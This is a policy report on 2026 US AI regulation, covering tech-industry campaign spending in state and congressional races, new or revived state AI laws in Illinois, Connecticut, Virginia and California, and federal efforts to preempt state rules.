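### Money in races for state office

California had by far the largest documented spending on state races. Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on races there, much of it to help moderate Democrats beat more progressive ones, according to CalMatters' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026). At least nine Democrats with business backing will join the legislature.

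| Committee | Main donors | Races | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| META California | Meta | Five Democratic campaigns for the California legislature | $2.6 million | At least three won |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | California legislature | $17 million | Many Democrats won; two Republican incumbents and a Republican Senate candidate lost |
| Grow California | Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper | California legislature | $24 million | Most won; candidates trailed in two districts in early returns |
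| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Florida governor | Over $2 million | Byron Donalds won |

Only META California, the committee with the smallest of the California sums, is openly focused on AI. Its stated goal is to elect people who are receptive to "AI innovation", while the other two committees say they don't advocate for any particular issue. Grow California's donors aren't clearly for or against AI regulation. Larsen helped pay for the campaign to elect Bores, and in October he said the state should stop building data centers until it had more AI regulation. Yet his committee spent millions against Jackie Elward, an Assembly candidate who wanted moratoriums on "anything related to AI." Not all of the $50 million should therefore be counted as spending against AI laws.

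This money can still affect AI laws by helping to elect the people who vote on them. Ada Briceño, a labor leader running for an Assembly seat, was leading her closest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, in her own campaign's polls. Between April 9 and the June 2 primary, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking her or promoting him. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido is now on his way to Sacramento. Briceño blames the money, and given the size of an Assembly district, she has a much stronger case than anyone who says the same about Bores. But Pulido's election is weak evidence of how he will vote on an AI bill.

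Meta put money into Republican campaigns in Texas, where it is building three data centers, and into at least four races for the Illinois legislature, according to The Decoder.

The networks also spent on races for governor. In Florida, Leading the Future moved $3 million to a state committee, American Mission Florida, and spent more than $2 million on ads for Donalds, a Republican. He then endorsed state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed, according to NDTV Profit. In California, Meta's group spent about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. In Tennessee, Public First Action backed Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws.

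### The November results

Two sponsors of state AI laws won seats in the US House on November 3. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will represent a California district, and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's 2024 Act, will represent that state's 8th District. Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Its Democratic arm spent about $600,000 against Rutinel's Republican opponent, Gabe Evans.

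Rutinel made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign and won. He is a slightly imperfect example of a candidate who won on AI regulation, though, because he had also co-sponsored the bill that repealed his own AI law.

Leading the Future had a higher success rate than Public First. Of its 48 candidates for Congress, 41 (85 percent) had won, with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of 17 (59 percent) for Public First, according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit. But some of Leading the Future's candidates had little record on AI, and many held safe seats. A network can raise its success rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway.

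The network did worse in close races. It and Building the Future spent an estimated $4.1 million to $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Public First's Republicans often lost too. It was a bad year for Republicans in general, so neither network's losses reliably show what voters think about AI rules.

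Both networks had largely withdrawn from contested races by then. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the election that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million into the Bores race. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Brockman canceled a planned second gift of $25 million after protests by OpenAI employees, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again.

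Opinion polls help explain the retreat, though they differ on how much voters care. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But research that Rogelberg cited in June ranked AI 29th in importance among 39 issues. Much of the anger in the autumn was about data centers, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Voters who don't want a data center nearby may not have a view on whether developers should report incidents within 72 hours.

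### Whether the money deters state lawmakers

Bores warned during his campaign that the spending would discourage other lawmakers from regulating AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said after the election that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of working on the subject. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and is usually on the other side of these arguments, also thinks the spending was partly a signal to politicians. In his account, Leading the Future was warning that anyone who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input would become a target, and Public First was promising to help them.

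There is broad agreement that deterrence was one purpose, but that doesn't show it worked, and the dates rule out part of the claim that it did.

| Date | Decision on a state law | Campaign money by then |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | None of these networks exists |
| August 2025 | Colorado postpones its AI Act | Leading the Future receives its first $25 million during the special session |
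| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Leading the Future has launched; Meta gives $45 million to its multistate committee |
| December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act after securing its rewrite | Leading the Future has named Bores as a target and begun its ads |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its Act; Illinois passes a frontier bill with audits | The ads against Bores have run for months; Meta has entered Illinois races |

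Campaign money from these networks can't explain the veto of SB 1047, and it almost certainly can't explain Colorado's delay. Polis, Weiser and the business groups had been asking for changes long before Andreessen and Horowitz made their first donations. In California, Newsom signed SB 53, which one major developer supported, after the new super PACs were announced.

New York fits the deterrence theory best. Hochul demanded the rewrite while Leading the Future was running ads against Bores, the bill's sponsor, as a warning to others, and the network accepted the weaker version. But Bores, the target of the ads, held out for stricter terms. Hochul wanted the changes, and the industry had been lobbying her directly for the same ones. That lobbying could explain her proposal to copy SB 53 even without the ads.

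Illinois is the strongest evidence on the other side. Its legislators had seen months of ads against Bores, and Meta's money had gone into some of their own races, yet they almost unanimously passed a stricter law than New York's.

The best-known sponsors mostly kept supporting AI regulation. Bores campaigned on it until the end of his race. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who sponsored the Utah bill that the White House opposed, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate. He won his June race and said he would keep working on the same issues in the Senate. Rutinel voted to weaken Colorado's law, but so did nearly every other legislator in the state, and the law's problems predated his campaign for Congress.

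These examples are skewed toward sponsors who fight back, because they get into the news. A legislator who reads about $8 million in attack ads and quietly decides to work on housing instead leaves no record. Some legislators are also more vulnerable than others. Bores was running for Congress and attracted a rich ally, but a first-term state representative with a campaign budget of $100,000 might reasonably doubt that Public First would help. The 2027 sessions will provide a better test, since they should show whether fewer legislators introduce frontier bills in the states where the committees spent most.

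The spending may also have encouraged some politicians. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, said after the election that members of Congress would fear the voters more than the super PACs, according to NDTV Profit. After 2026, the same is plausibly true of state politicians. That may not last, since Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election and says it will spend in 2028. California Leads has said much the same.

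### Punishing a legislator and repealing a law

Defeating a sponsor does not undo an existing law, because repealing it takes another act of the legislature. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warned people who want new federal rules that AI regulation can't pass Congress without 60 votes in the Senate. At the state level, the difficulty of passing legislation also protects existing rules.

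Campaign money is therefore better suited to blocking new laws than to repealing existing ones. California's SB 53 passed the state Senate 37–0, so nine new members with business backing would not have stopped it. But SB 1047 received 48 votes in the Assembly, where a bill needs 41, so eight defections would have defeated it. If someone tries to bring back the audits or the release ban, a handful of moderates could decide the outcome, especially if they sit on the right committees. None of the nine has yet voted on such a bill as a legislator, so these counts indicate only how close the vote might be.

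Within a few months, three of the states with the most prominent AI laws will have lost a leading sponsor of those laws to national politics. Wiener and Rutinel are leaving their legislatures because they won their races, and Bores left his after losing. Other legislators can take over, but at first they will know less about how the laws came about and which concessions the sponsors made to pass them. In this respect, electing a sponsor to Congress may weaken a law's defenses at home as much as defeating one.

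### Offices that change hands in January 2027

Newsom and Polis will leave office in January 2027 because of term limits. Each did more than any single legislator to shape the contents of his state's AI laws. California's next governor will decide whether to sign any bill that restores the audits, and Colorado's will inherit a law that Polis spent two years asking for.

Colorado will also get a new attorney general, because Weiser's last term ends the same month. That change may matter more at first. Weiser agreed to the pause in xAI's lawsuit. His successor could defend the law more aggressively or reach another agreement with xAI, and neither would require a legislative vote.

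Control also changed in Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Michigan and Arizona, where Democrats will hold the governorship and both chambers, according to American Journal News' *Forward Majority celebrates Democratic trifecta wins in four states*, an article about a group that works to elect Democrats. Frontier bills may be easier to pass there. But Democrats also had full control of each state when California vetoed, New York rewrote and Colorado repealed AI rules.

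## Illinois, Connecticut, Virginia and California: bills that returned or went further

A list of well-known defeats exaggerates how often state AI rules fail, because it leaves out what happens to a bill after it loses. The Los Angeles Times reported that by June 2026, state lawmakers had backed away from several broad bills that governors opposed but were returning with more targeted ones.

A bill that fails and returns can become law unchanged, narrower or stronger. A count of bills that eventually passed doesn't distinguish these outcomes, so the duties in each version matter more than the count. A state can also go further than its neighbors without first losing a bill, as Illinois did.

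### Audits in Illinois and California

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The Act requires yearly audits, which California and New York legislators had both cut from their frontier bills before passing them. Most of the Act combines the stricter parts of those two states' laws. It has New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, registration fees and higher fines for repeat violations, along with whistleblower protections like California's. Unlike SB 1047, it has no ban on dangerous releases and no shutdown requirement.

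The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting January 1, 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may insist on a review at its own offices and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

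The auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own safety plan. Suppose a company promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons and to have a senior executive sign off on the results. The auditor would check that the company ran the test and that the executive signed. If the plan let the executive approve a model with alarming results, the auditor could still report full compliance. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, made the same point in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). He called the law "a huge step forward" but wanted outside evaluators to judge whether a model is ready for release.

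Even so, the audits would provide a check on compliance that California lacks. A leading legislator there complained that nobody could tell whether companies were complying with SB 53. Illinois auditors must also assess a developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the executives responsible for safety have real authority.

SB 315 passed quickly once it was rewritten. The bill dated from January 2025, but a Senate amendment replaced its entire text in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the amendment on May 11. The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110–0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Republican leaders in both chambers became co-sponsors.

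OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. On the day of the House vote, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit the laws of all three states, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits. Its representative told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards.

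An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, helps explain the companies' support for SB 315. Both bills require yearly audits, but the earlier one would also have made developers publish a risk assessment report every 90 days and let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation. Under SB 315, the regular reports are confidential and cover only risks from a company's internal use of its models, and the attorney general can seek only fines. SB 315 does add a fixed deadline for incident reports and triples the maximum fine for repeat violations. It goes further than California and New York did, but not clearly further than the earlier Illinois bill.

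The audits start almost 18 months after Pritzker signed the Act, a little less than the 21 months Colorado originally allowed for its 2024 Act. Illinois legislators will have all of 2027 to change the audit duty before any company has had to pay for an audit. They could cite TechNet's objection as a reason for delay, because the Act calls for audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and those may not exist for frontier AI when the audits begin.

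Repeal looks less likely in Illinois than it was in Colorado. Unlike Polis, Pritzker did not ask for changes when he signed the bill, and he criticized Congress at the time for failing to pass similar rules. Nobody in the Illinois House voted against the bill. The audits apply to only a few very large companies, two of which endorsed it. A postponement is more plausible, since legislators could grant one and still say they supported the law.

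The Illinois Act also lets developers comply with a federal standard instead, but only if that standard has substantially equivalent or stricter requirements for incident reporting and independent audits. Congress could still override the whole Act.

On September 9, 2026, a year after California legislators had removed the audits from SB 53, Newsom signed two bills to build up the auditing profession. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets up independent verification organizations, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "effectively super-auditors" because they would assess whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum.

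SB 813's framework is voluntary, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the Democrat who wrote the bill. McNerney said the bill carried out one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert panel. The bill changed after the Senate passed it 31–7 in January. FastDemocracy listed it then as *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*, but the signed law puts the Government Operations Agency in charge. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. The associations may have opposed even a voluntary scheme because a later legislature could easily make it compulsory.

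California has restored only part of what was dropped from SB 53. The dropped provision would have required large developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 lets them choose whether to hire one, and AB 1405 regulates the auditors.

The two states' laws could still complement each other. Illinois requires audits but sets few qualifications for auditors. California will register auditors, though its frontier developers don't have to hire them. If California's registry is working well by late 2027, TechNet will have a weaker argument for postponing the Illinois audits, and restoring the audits to SB 53 would be more practical.

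### Connecticut's deal after two veto threats

State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, got broad AI bills through the Connecticut Senate in two successive sessions, but both failed when Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened to veto them, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. Lamont feared that broad regulation would drive businesses out of the state. In 2025 the House refused to hold a floor vote.

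In 2026 Maroney and Lamont made a deal. CT Mirror reported that the Senate passed SB 5 by 32–4 and the House gave it final approval by 131–17 on May 1. Lamont signed it later that month. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Connecticut Governor's Office, 2026) describes the law as the joint work of Lamont, Maroney and Attorney General William Tong.

The law has 39 sections and covers much more than AI in hiring. Its main AI provisions, as summarized in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* and news reports, are:

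- Employers must tell workers and applicants about AI tools used in employment decisions, including the types of personal data involved and where the data came from.
- Companion chatbots may interact with minors only if they have protections against encouraging self-destructive behavior and offer tools for parents.
- Developers must include data in AI-generated content that lets people identify its origin.
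- Employees of frontier AI companies get whistleblower protections.
- Employers must disclose AI's role in certain layoffs.
- The state must plan a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies can test products under relaxed rules.

Maroney's main concession was dropping a duty to look for harm before it happens. According to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight, the employment rules require disclosure but no risk assessments or internal governance, and they do not address "algorithmic discrimination". The omitted duties were the central ones in Colorado's 2024 Act, the leading example of the broad approach. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) says companies must set up governance programs and risk assessments, which conflicts with Holland & Knight's account of the employment rules. That statement may be advice on how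 to comply, or it may refer to other parts of the law.

The employment rules thus resemble Colorado's 2026 law, which also tells applicants about the software without making employers check it for discrimination.

Maroney got some strong provisions in return. IBTimes UK reports that parents can sue over violations of the chatbot rules and recover punitive damages and legal fees. The frontier laws in New York and Illinois don't let private citizens sue. SB 5 also gives frontier whistleblowers more protection than New York's RAISE Act does. It is narrower on discrimination than a Colorado-style law but covers more subjects.

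The Connecticut law's provisions take effect between October 2026 and January 2028, and its employer notices apply only to tools that businesses deploy from October 1, 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026). Employers who dislike the notices can therefore ask for changes in the 2027 session. Lamont helped write the law, so he will probably be less receptive than Polis was in Colorado, though he could still agree to a delay.

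### Virginia's veto of HB 2094

Virginia came close to adopting a law on high-risk AI in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill, HB 2094, on March 24. Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, sponsored it. Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) called the bill the year's first major test of sweeping AI regulation.

Virginia's bill covered AI used in important decisions about education, jobs, loans, health care and legal services, according to *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* (2025) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Developers would have had to disclose each system's purpose, risks and limits, summarize how they had tested it, and work to prevent discrimination. Companies using the systems would have had to adopt a risk-management plan or follow a recognized industry framework. The attorney general could have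 sought civil penalties starting in July 2026.

Youngkin said the bill would put "onerous burdens" on business owners and lead to job losses in the state, CIO Dive reported. A month earlier, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had asked him to veto it. The Chamber argued that existing laws already covered many uses of AI and that nobody had properly studied what the bill's liability rules and impact assessments would cost small businesses. Asking for that evidence was reasonable, but it would have been hard to provide in full because no state had yet enforced a comparable law.

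Some consumer advocates also opposed the bill, because they thought it was too weak. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) argued that the bill's loopholes and exemptions would have made it almost meaningless in practice. On that view, the veto deprived Virginians of very little protection and left room for a better bill. But advocates who hold out for a stronger law risk not getting one, and in the meantime residents have neither version.

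The House sustained the veto on April 2, 2025, the last action listed in the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2094*. That ended the bill, but a legislator can still reintroduce the same duties in a new one. Youngkin left office in January 2026, and Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded him. The old bill's record doesn't show whether those duties could become law under her.

### California's limit on AI-only firing

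McNerney, who wrote SB 813, also wrote the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Newsom vetoed once and then signed in a narrower form. Newsom vetoed the first version, SB 7, on October 13, 2025. He agreed that employers could harm workers with unregulated automation, but objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses with "the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He had made a similar complaint about SB 1047 a year earlier.

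Newsom's objections were easier to act on this time. He pointed to the notices and to a restriction on customer ratings that he thought could stop employers from rewarding their best workers. McNerney promised to work with the governor's office on a new bill, and Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026.

The table uses Karasik's *Robo Boss Rejection* (2025) for the vetoed bill and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) for the new law.

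| Duty | SB 7 (vetoed October 2025) | SB 947 (effective July 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Nearly all employment decisions, including pay, hours, hiring and promotion | Discipline and firing |
| Contractors | Covered | Not covered |
| Notice before use | At least 30 days, for most decisions other than hiring | None |
| Discipline or firing by AI alone | Banned | Banned |
| Human review of discipline and firing | Required | Required; the employer can't use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate |
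| Notice after the decision | Required if the employer relied mainly on AI | Required if the employer relied mainly on AI |
| Customer ratings | Could not be the main data for employment decisions | May help a reviewer corroborate a decision |

The central protection remained in the bill. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reviews timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. If a human reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's flag to fire or discipline her.

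SB 947 drops more of SB 7's protections for other workers. SB 7 would have covered a contract delivery driver if an app cut off his access to work, but SB 947 does not. SB 947 also omits the advance notice that SB 7 would have required for a warehouse employee whose hours depend on scheduling software.

SB 947 also doesn't define when an employer "primarily relies" on the software, and the duties to corroborate a decision and notify the employee apply only in that case. An employer could claim that the software's score was only one of several factors, and the courts will probably have to decide when that is true. The labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can all enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), so enforcement doesn't depend on one official as it does in Colorado.

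In 2025, Newsom had also said that California's privacy agency was about to adopt rules on automated decisions, and that he wanted to see how well they worked before enacting anything new. He signed SB 947 less than a year later. He may have changed his mind about waiting, but the cuts to the bill make it more plausible that his other objections had mattered more.

### How often a veto is final

None of these bills became law in the same or a stronger form after a governor had blocked it. California replaced SB 1047 with the weaker SB 53 and SB 7 with the narrower SB 947, and Connecticut dropped its broad approach to get Lamont's signature. Illinois enacted a stronger rule than other states, but Pritzker had not vetoed an earlier version.

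The likely reason is that each sponsor had to satisfy the same governor who had blocked the earlier bill: Newsom for SB 53 and SB 947, and Lamont for SB 5. A new governor would have no past objections to defend, so the duties lost from SB 1047 may have a better chance under Newsom's successor.

These cases show that a veto isn't always final, but they can't show how often it is, because most of them are notable for the sponsor's later success. Suppose governors vetoed 40 AI bills over three years and four returned as narrower laws. The veto would have been final for 90 percent of the bills, but a review of successful comebacks would include only the other four.

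To estimate how often vetoed AI bills return, a researcher would need to list every AI bill that governors vetoed in a given period and follow each one for the same number of sessions. Otherwise, recent vetoes would look more final than old ones because the bills' sponsors have had less time to try again. The researcher would also need to decide whether to count bills that failed under a veto threat, such as the two Connecticut bills that never reached Lamont's desk.

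Tracking individual duties would be better still, because a single veto can end one duty and only delay another. If Newsom had signed SB 7 in October 2025, it would ordinarily have taken effect in January 2026, so his veto delayed California's ban on firing by AI alone by about 18 months. The requirement to give workers 30 days' advance notice has not come back.

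## Federal AI policy since 2023 and its effect on state lawmakers

Governors and state legislators made most of the decisions that blocked or weakened AI laws in California, New York and Colorado. Federal officials changed federal AI policy several times, which gave states a reason to legislate, and from 2025 they tried to stop states from doing so.

### Federal rules that changed without a vote in Congress

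President Biden's executive order of October 2023 placed the first federal duties on frontier developers. Under the 1950 Defense Production Act, they had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and three days later told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. California, New York and Illinois have since used the same threshold in their own laws.

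A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The department dropped it on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Biden administration had also set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models from companies that volunteer, but it now focuses more on national security and on protecting American companies from foreign regulation.

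The administration has since loosened some chip restrictions and tightened others. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. The administration also partly restored oversight of AI models. In June 2026, Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

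| Date | Change | Who decided | Direction | Did the old rule already bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Revocation of the 2023 executive order | President Trump | Weaker: no more reports from developers | Yes |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the chip-export rule | Commerce Department | Weaker: no limits by country | No, compliance was two days away |
| June 2025 | New name and mission for the AI Safety Institute | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Unclear: testing was voluntary before and after | No |
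| December 2025 | Permission to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers | Trump administration | Weaker | Yes |
| June 2026 | Voluntary reviews of frontier models | President Trump | Slightly stronger | No earlier rule remained |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting restricted chips abroad | Commerce Department | Stronger | Yes, export rules with a loophole |

Federal AI policy changed six times in 22 months without a vote in Congress. The changes didn't reverse any federal law, because Congress had never passed a rule on frontier AI. But they make federal policy very volatile, because a president can issue an executive order without persuading any legislators, and the next president can cancel it just as easily.

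### The failed moratorium and Executive Order 14365

The first serious attempt to displace state AI laws was a provision in Trump's 2025 budget bill that would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on them. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, later called the prospect of ten years without state enforcement "genuinely scary" in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*.

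Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which appears in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave federal officials these tasks:

- The attorney general had to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days.
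- The department also had to make states on that list ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider making grants depend on a state's not enacting such a law, or on its agreeing not to enforce one while it received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
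- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models change truthful outputs.

The order names only one state law, Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but frontier AI laws could also be targeted. The order required the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosure.

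The White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers. But the order's exceptions for child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI apply only to the law that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. They don't limit the task force's lawsuits or the conditions on grants.

### Why the president cannot cancel a state law

Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wrote four days after Trump signed the executive order that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right, because an executive order only instructs federal officials. Under the Constitution, valid federal statutes override state law, and an agency's regulations sometimes can too if Congress gave the agency the power to issue them. SB 53 took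 effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, which did not make any of the law's duties unenforceable.

But the order relies mostly on lawsuits and withholding money, neither of which requires the power to cancel a law. A lawsuit succeeds only if a judge agrees, and no court has accepted the Justice Department's arguments against a state AI law. The department's main move so far has been to join xAI's case against Colorado, which ended in an agreed pause. In June 2026 the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law or withholding money. That overlooks the Colorado case but seems right about the money.

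The threat to broadband funds could still influence legislators. The program has $42.5 billion, and the order targets what states have left after paying to build networks. Blair Levin, an analyst at New Street, told Fierce Network that states would probably press the government to define "onerous" but might choose not to fight so they could get their money quickly. The condition on other grants could weaken existing laws more. State officials who agreed not to enforce an AI law during a grant would suspend it, possibly without a legislative vote.

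The order gave the FTC until March 2026 to issue its statement, but the commissioners didn't vote until July 1, and then only to ask for comments on a proposal. The theory is that a state forces developers to deceive people if it makes them alter a model's truthful answers. On that view, a law like Colorado's 2024 Act, which the state had already replaced, is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC can't preempt state law. Even a final statement would only give the agency's opinion, and a court could reject it.

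The theory hardly fits laws on frontier models, since a company can publish a safety plan or report an incident without changing its model's output. The FCC's proposed disclosure standard would fit them much better. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, have opposed the FCC's proposal.

In March 2026 the White House also sent Congress a four-page framework for a national AI law. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but the framework itself did not change any law. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told NPR that one federal standard would be better than 50 state ones, but that this proposal did not "earn the right" to replace them. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that the administration needed Congress to replace the state standards, and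 that Congress needed a deal between the parties to do so.

### The three-year freeze and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered such a deal on June 4, 2026. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. States could still have regulated how people use the models. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check their compliance every six months.

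Sources disagree on whether the draft would have overridden the states' frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says it would not. But Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The explanation from Trahan's office is better evidence of the sponsors' intent.

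Brad Carson, who co-founded the super PAC network Public First, said the draft would turn the state laws from a floor into a "federal ceiling". On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. The draft's time limit gave the state laws some protection. Preemption normally makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it, so SB 53 could have come back into force when the freeze ended. The federal audit and transparency duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them.

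Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows its referral to two House committees that day. The text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) is stricter than any of the three state laws in several ways:

- Safety plans would have to meet federal minimum requirements, whereas SB 53 leaves most of the content to the company.
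- The largest developers would need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, on top of a yearly check that they follow their own plans. Illinois requires only the yearly check.
- Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would have had a much harder time arguing that the attack on Hugging Face fell below this threshold than below California's.
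- The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

The bill would also cover some developers that the state laws treat as small. For example, a company that had spent $1.2 billion on AI development over three years and had $60 million in revenue would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill but would fall far below the state laws' revenue threshold.

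Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The section doesn't define "new", so California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. Unlike the June draft, the section has no expiration date.

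It also takes effect immediately. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, and a court read Section 9 as the bill's sponsors do, developers could stop sending incident reports to the states that day, but the Commerce Department would have until August 28 to set up a way to receive federal ones. Capitol Releases quotes the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, as asking Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready.

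Section 9 would preserve state rules for companies that use AI, laws that protect minors, and laws that apply to everyone rather than to AI developers in particular. Most of Colorado's 2026 law would therefore survive. The wording might even allow a ban on dangerous releases like the one in SB 1047, because such a ban doesn't require disclosures, audits or incident reports. A developer would probably argue that the ban conflicts with the commerce secretary's power to decide which models are too dangerous.

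### Floor preemption and the new Congress

On November 19, 2026, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published an outline that reverses Section 9. It calls for floor preemption, under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one, but federal law would override weaker state laws. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

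Incident deadlines show how a federal floor would work. A 72-hour federal deadline would replace California's usual 15 days and match the deadline in New York and Illinois, but states could still require reports within 24 hours. Laws are harder to compare when each is stricter in a different way. For example, a state might have a 24-hour deadline but no audit requirement, while the federal law requires audits but allows 72 hours for reports. The state could keep its deadline if courts compared the laws duty by duty, but might lose it if they compared them as a whole. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it isn't clear who would decide which law is stricter.

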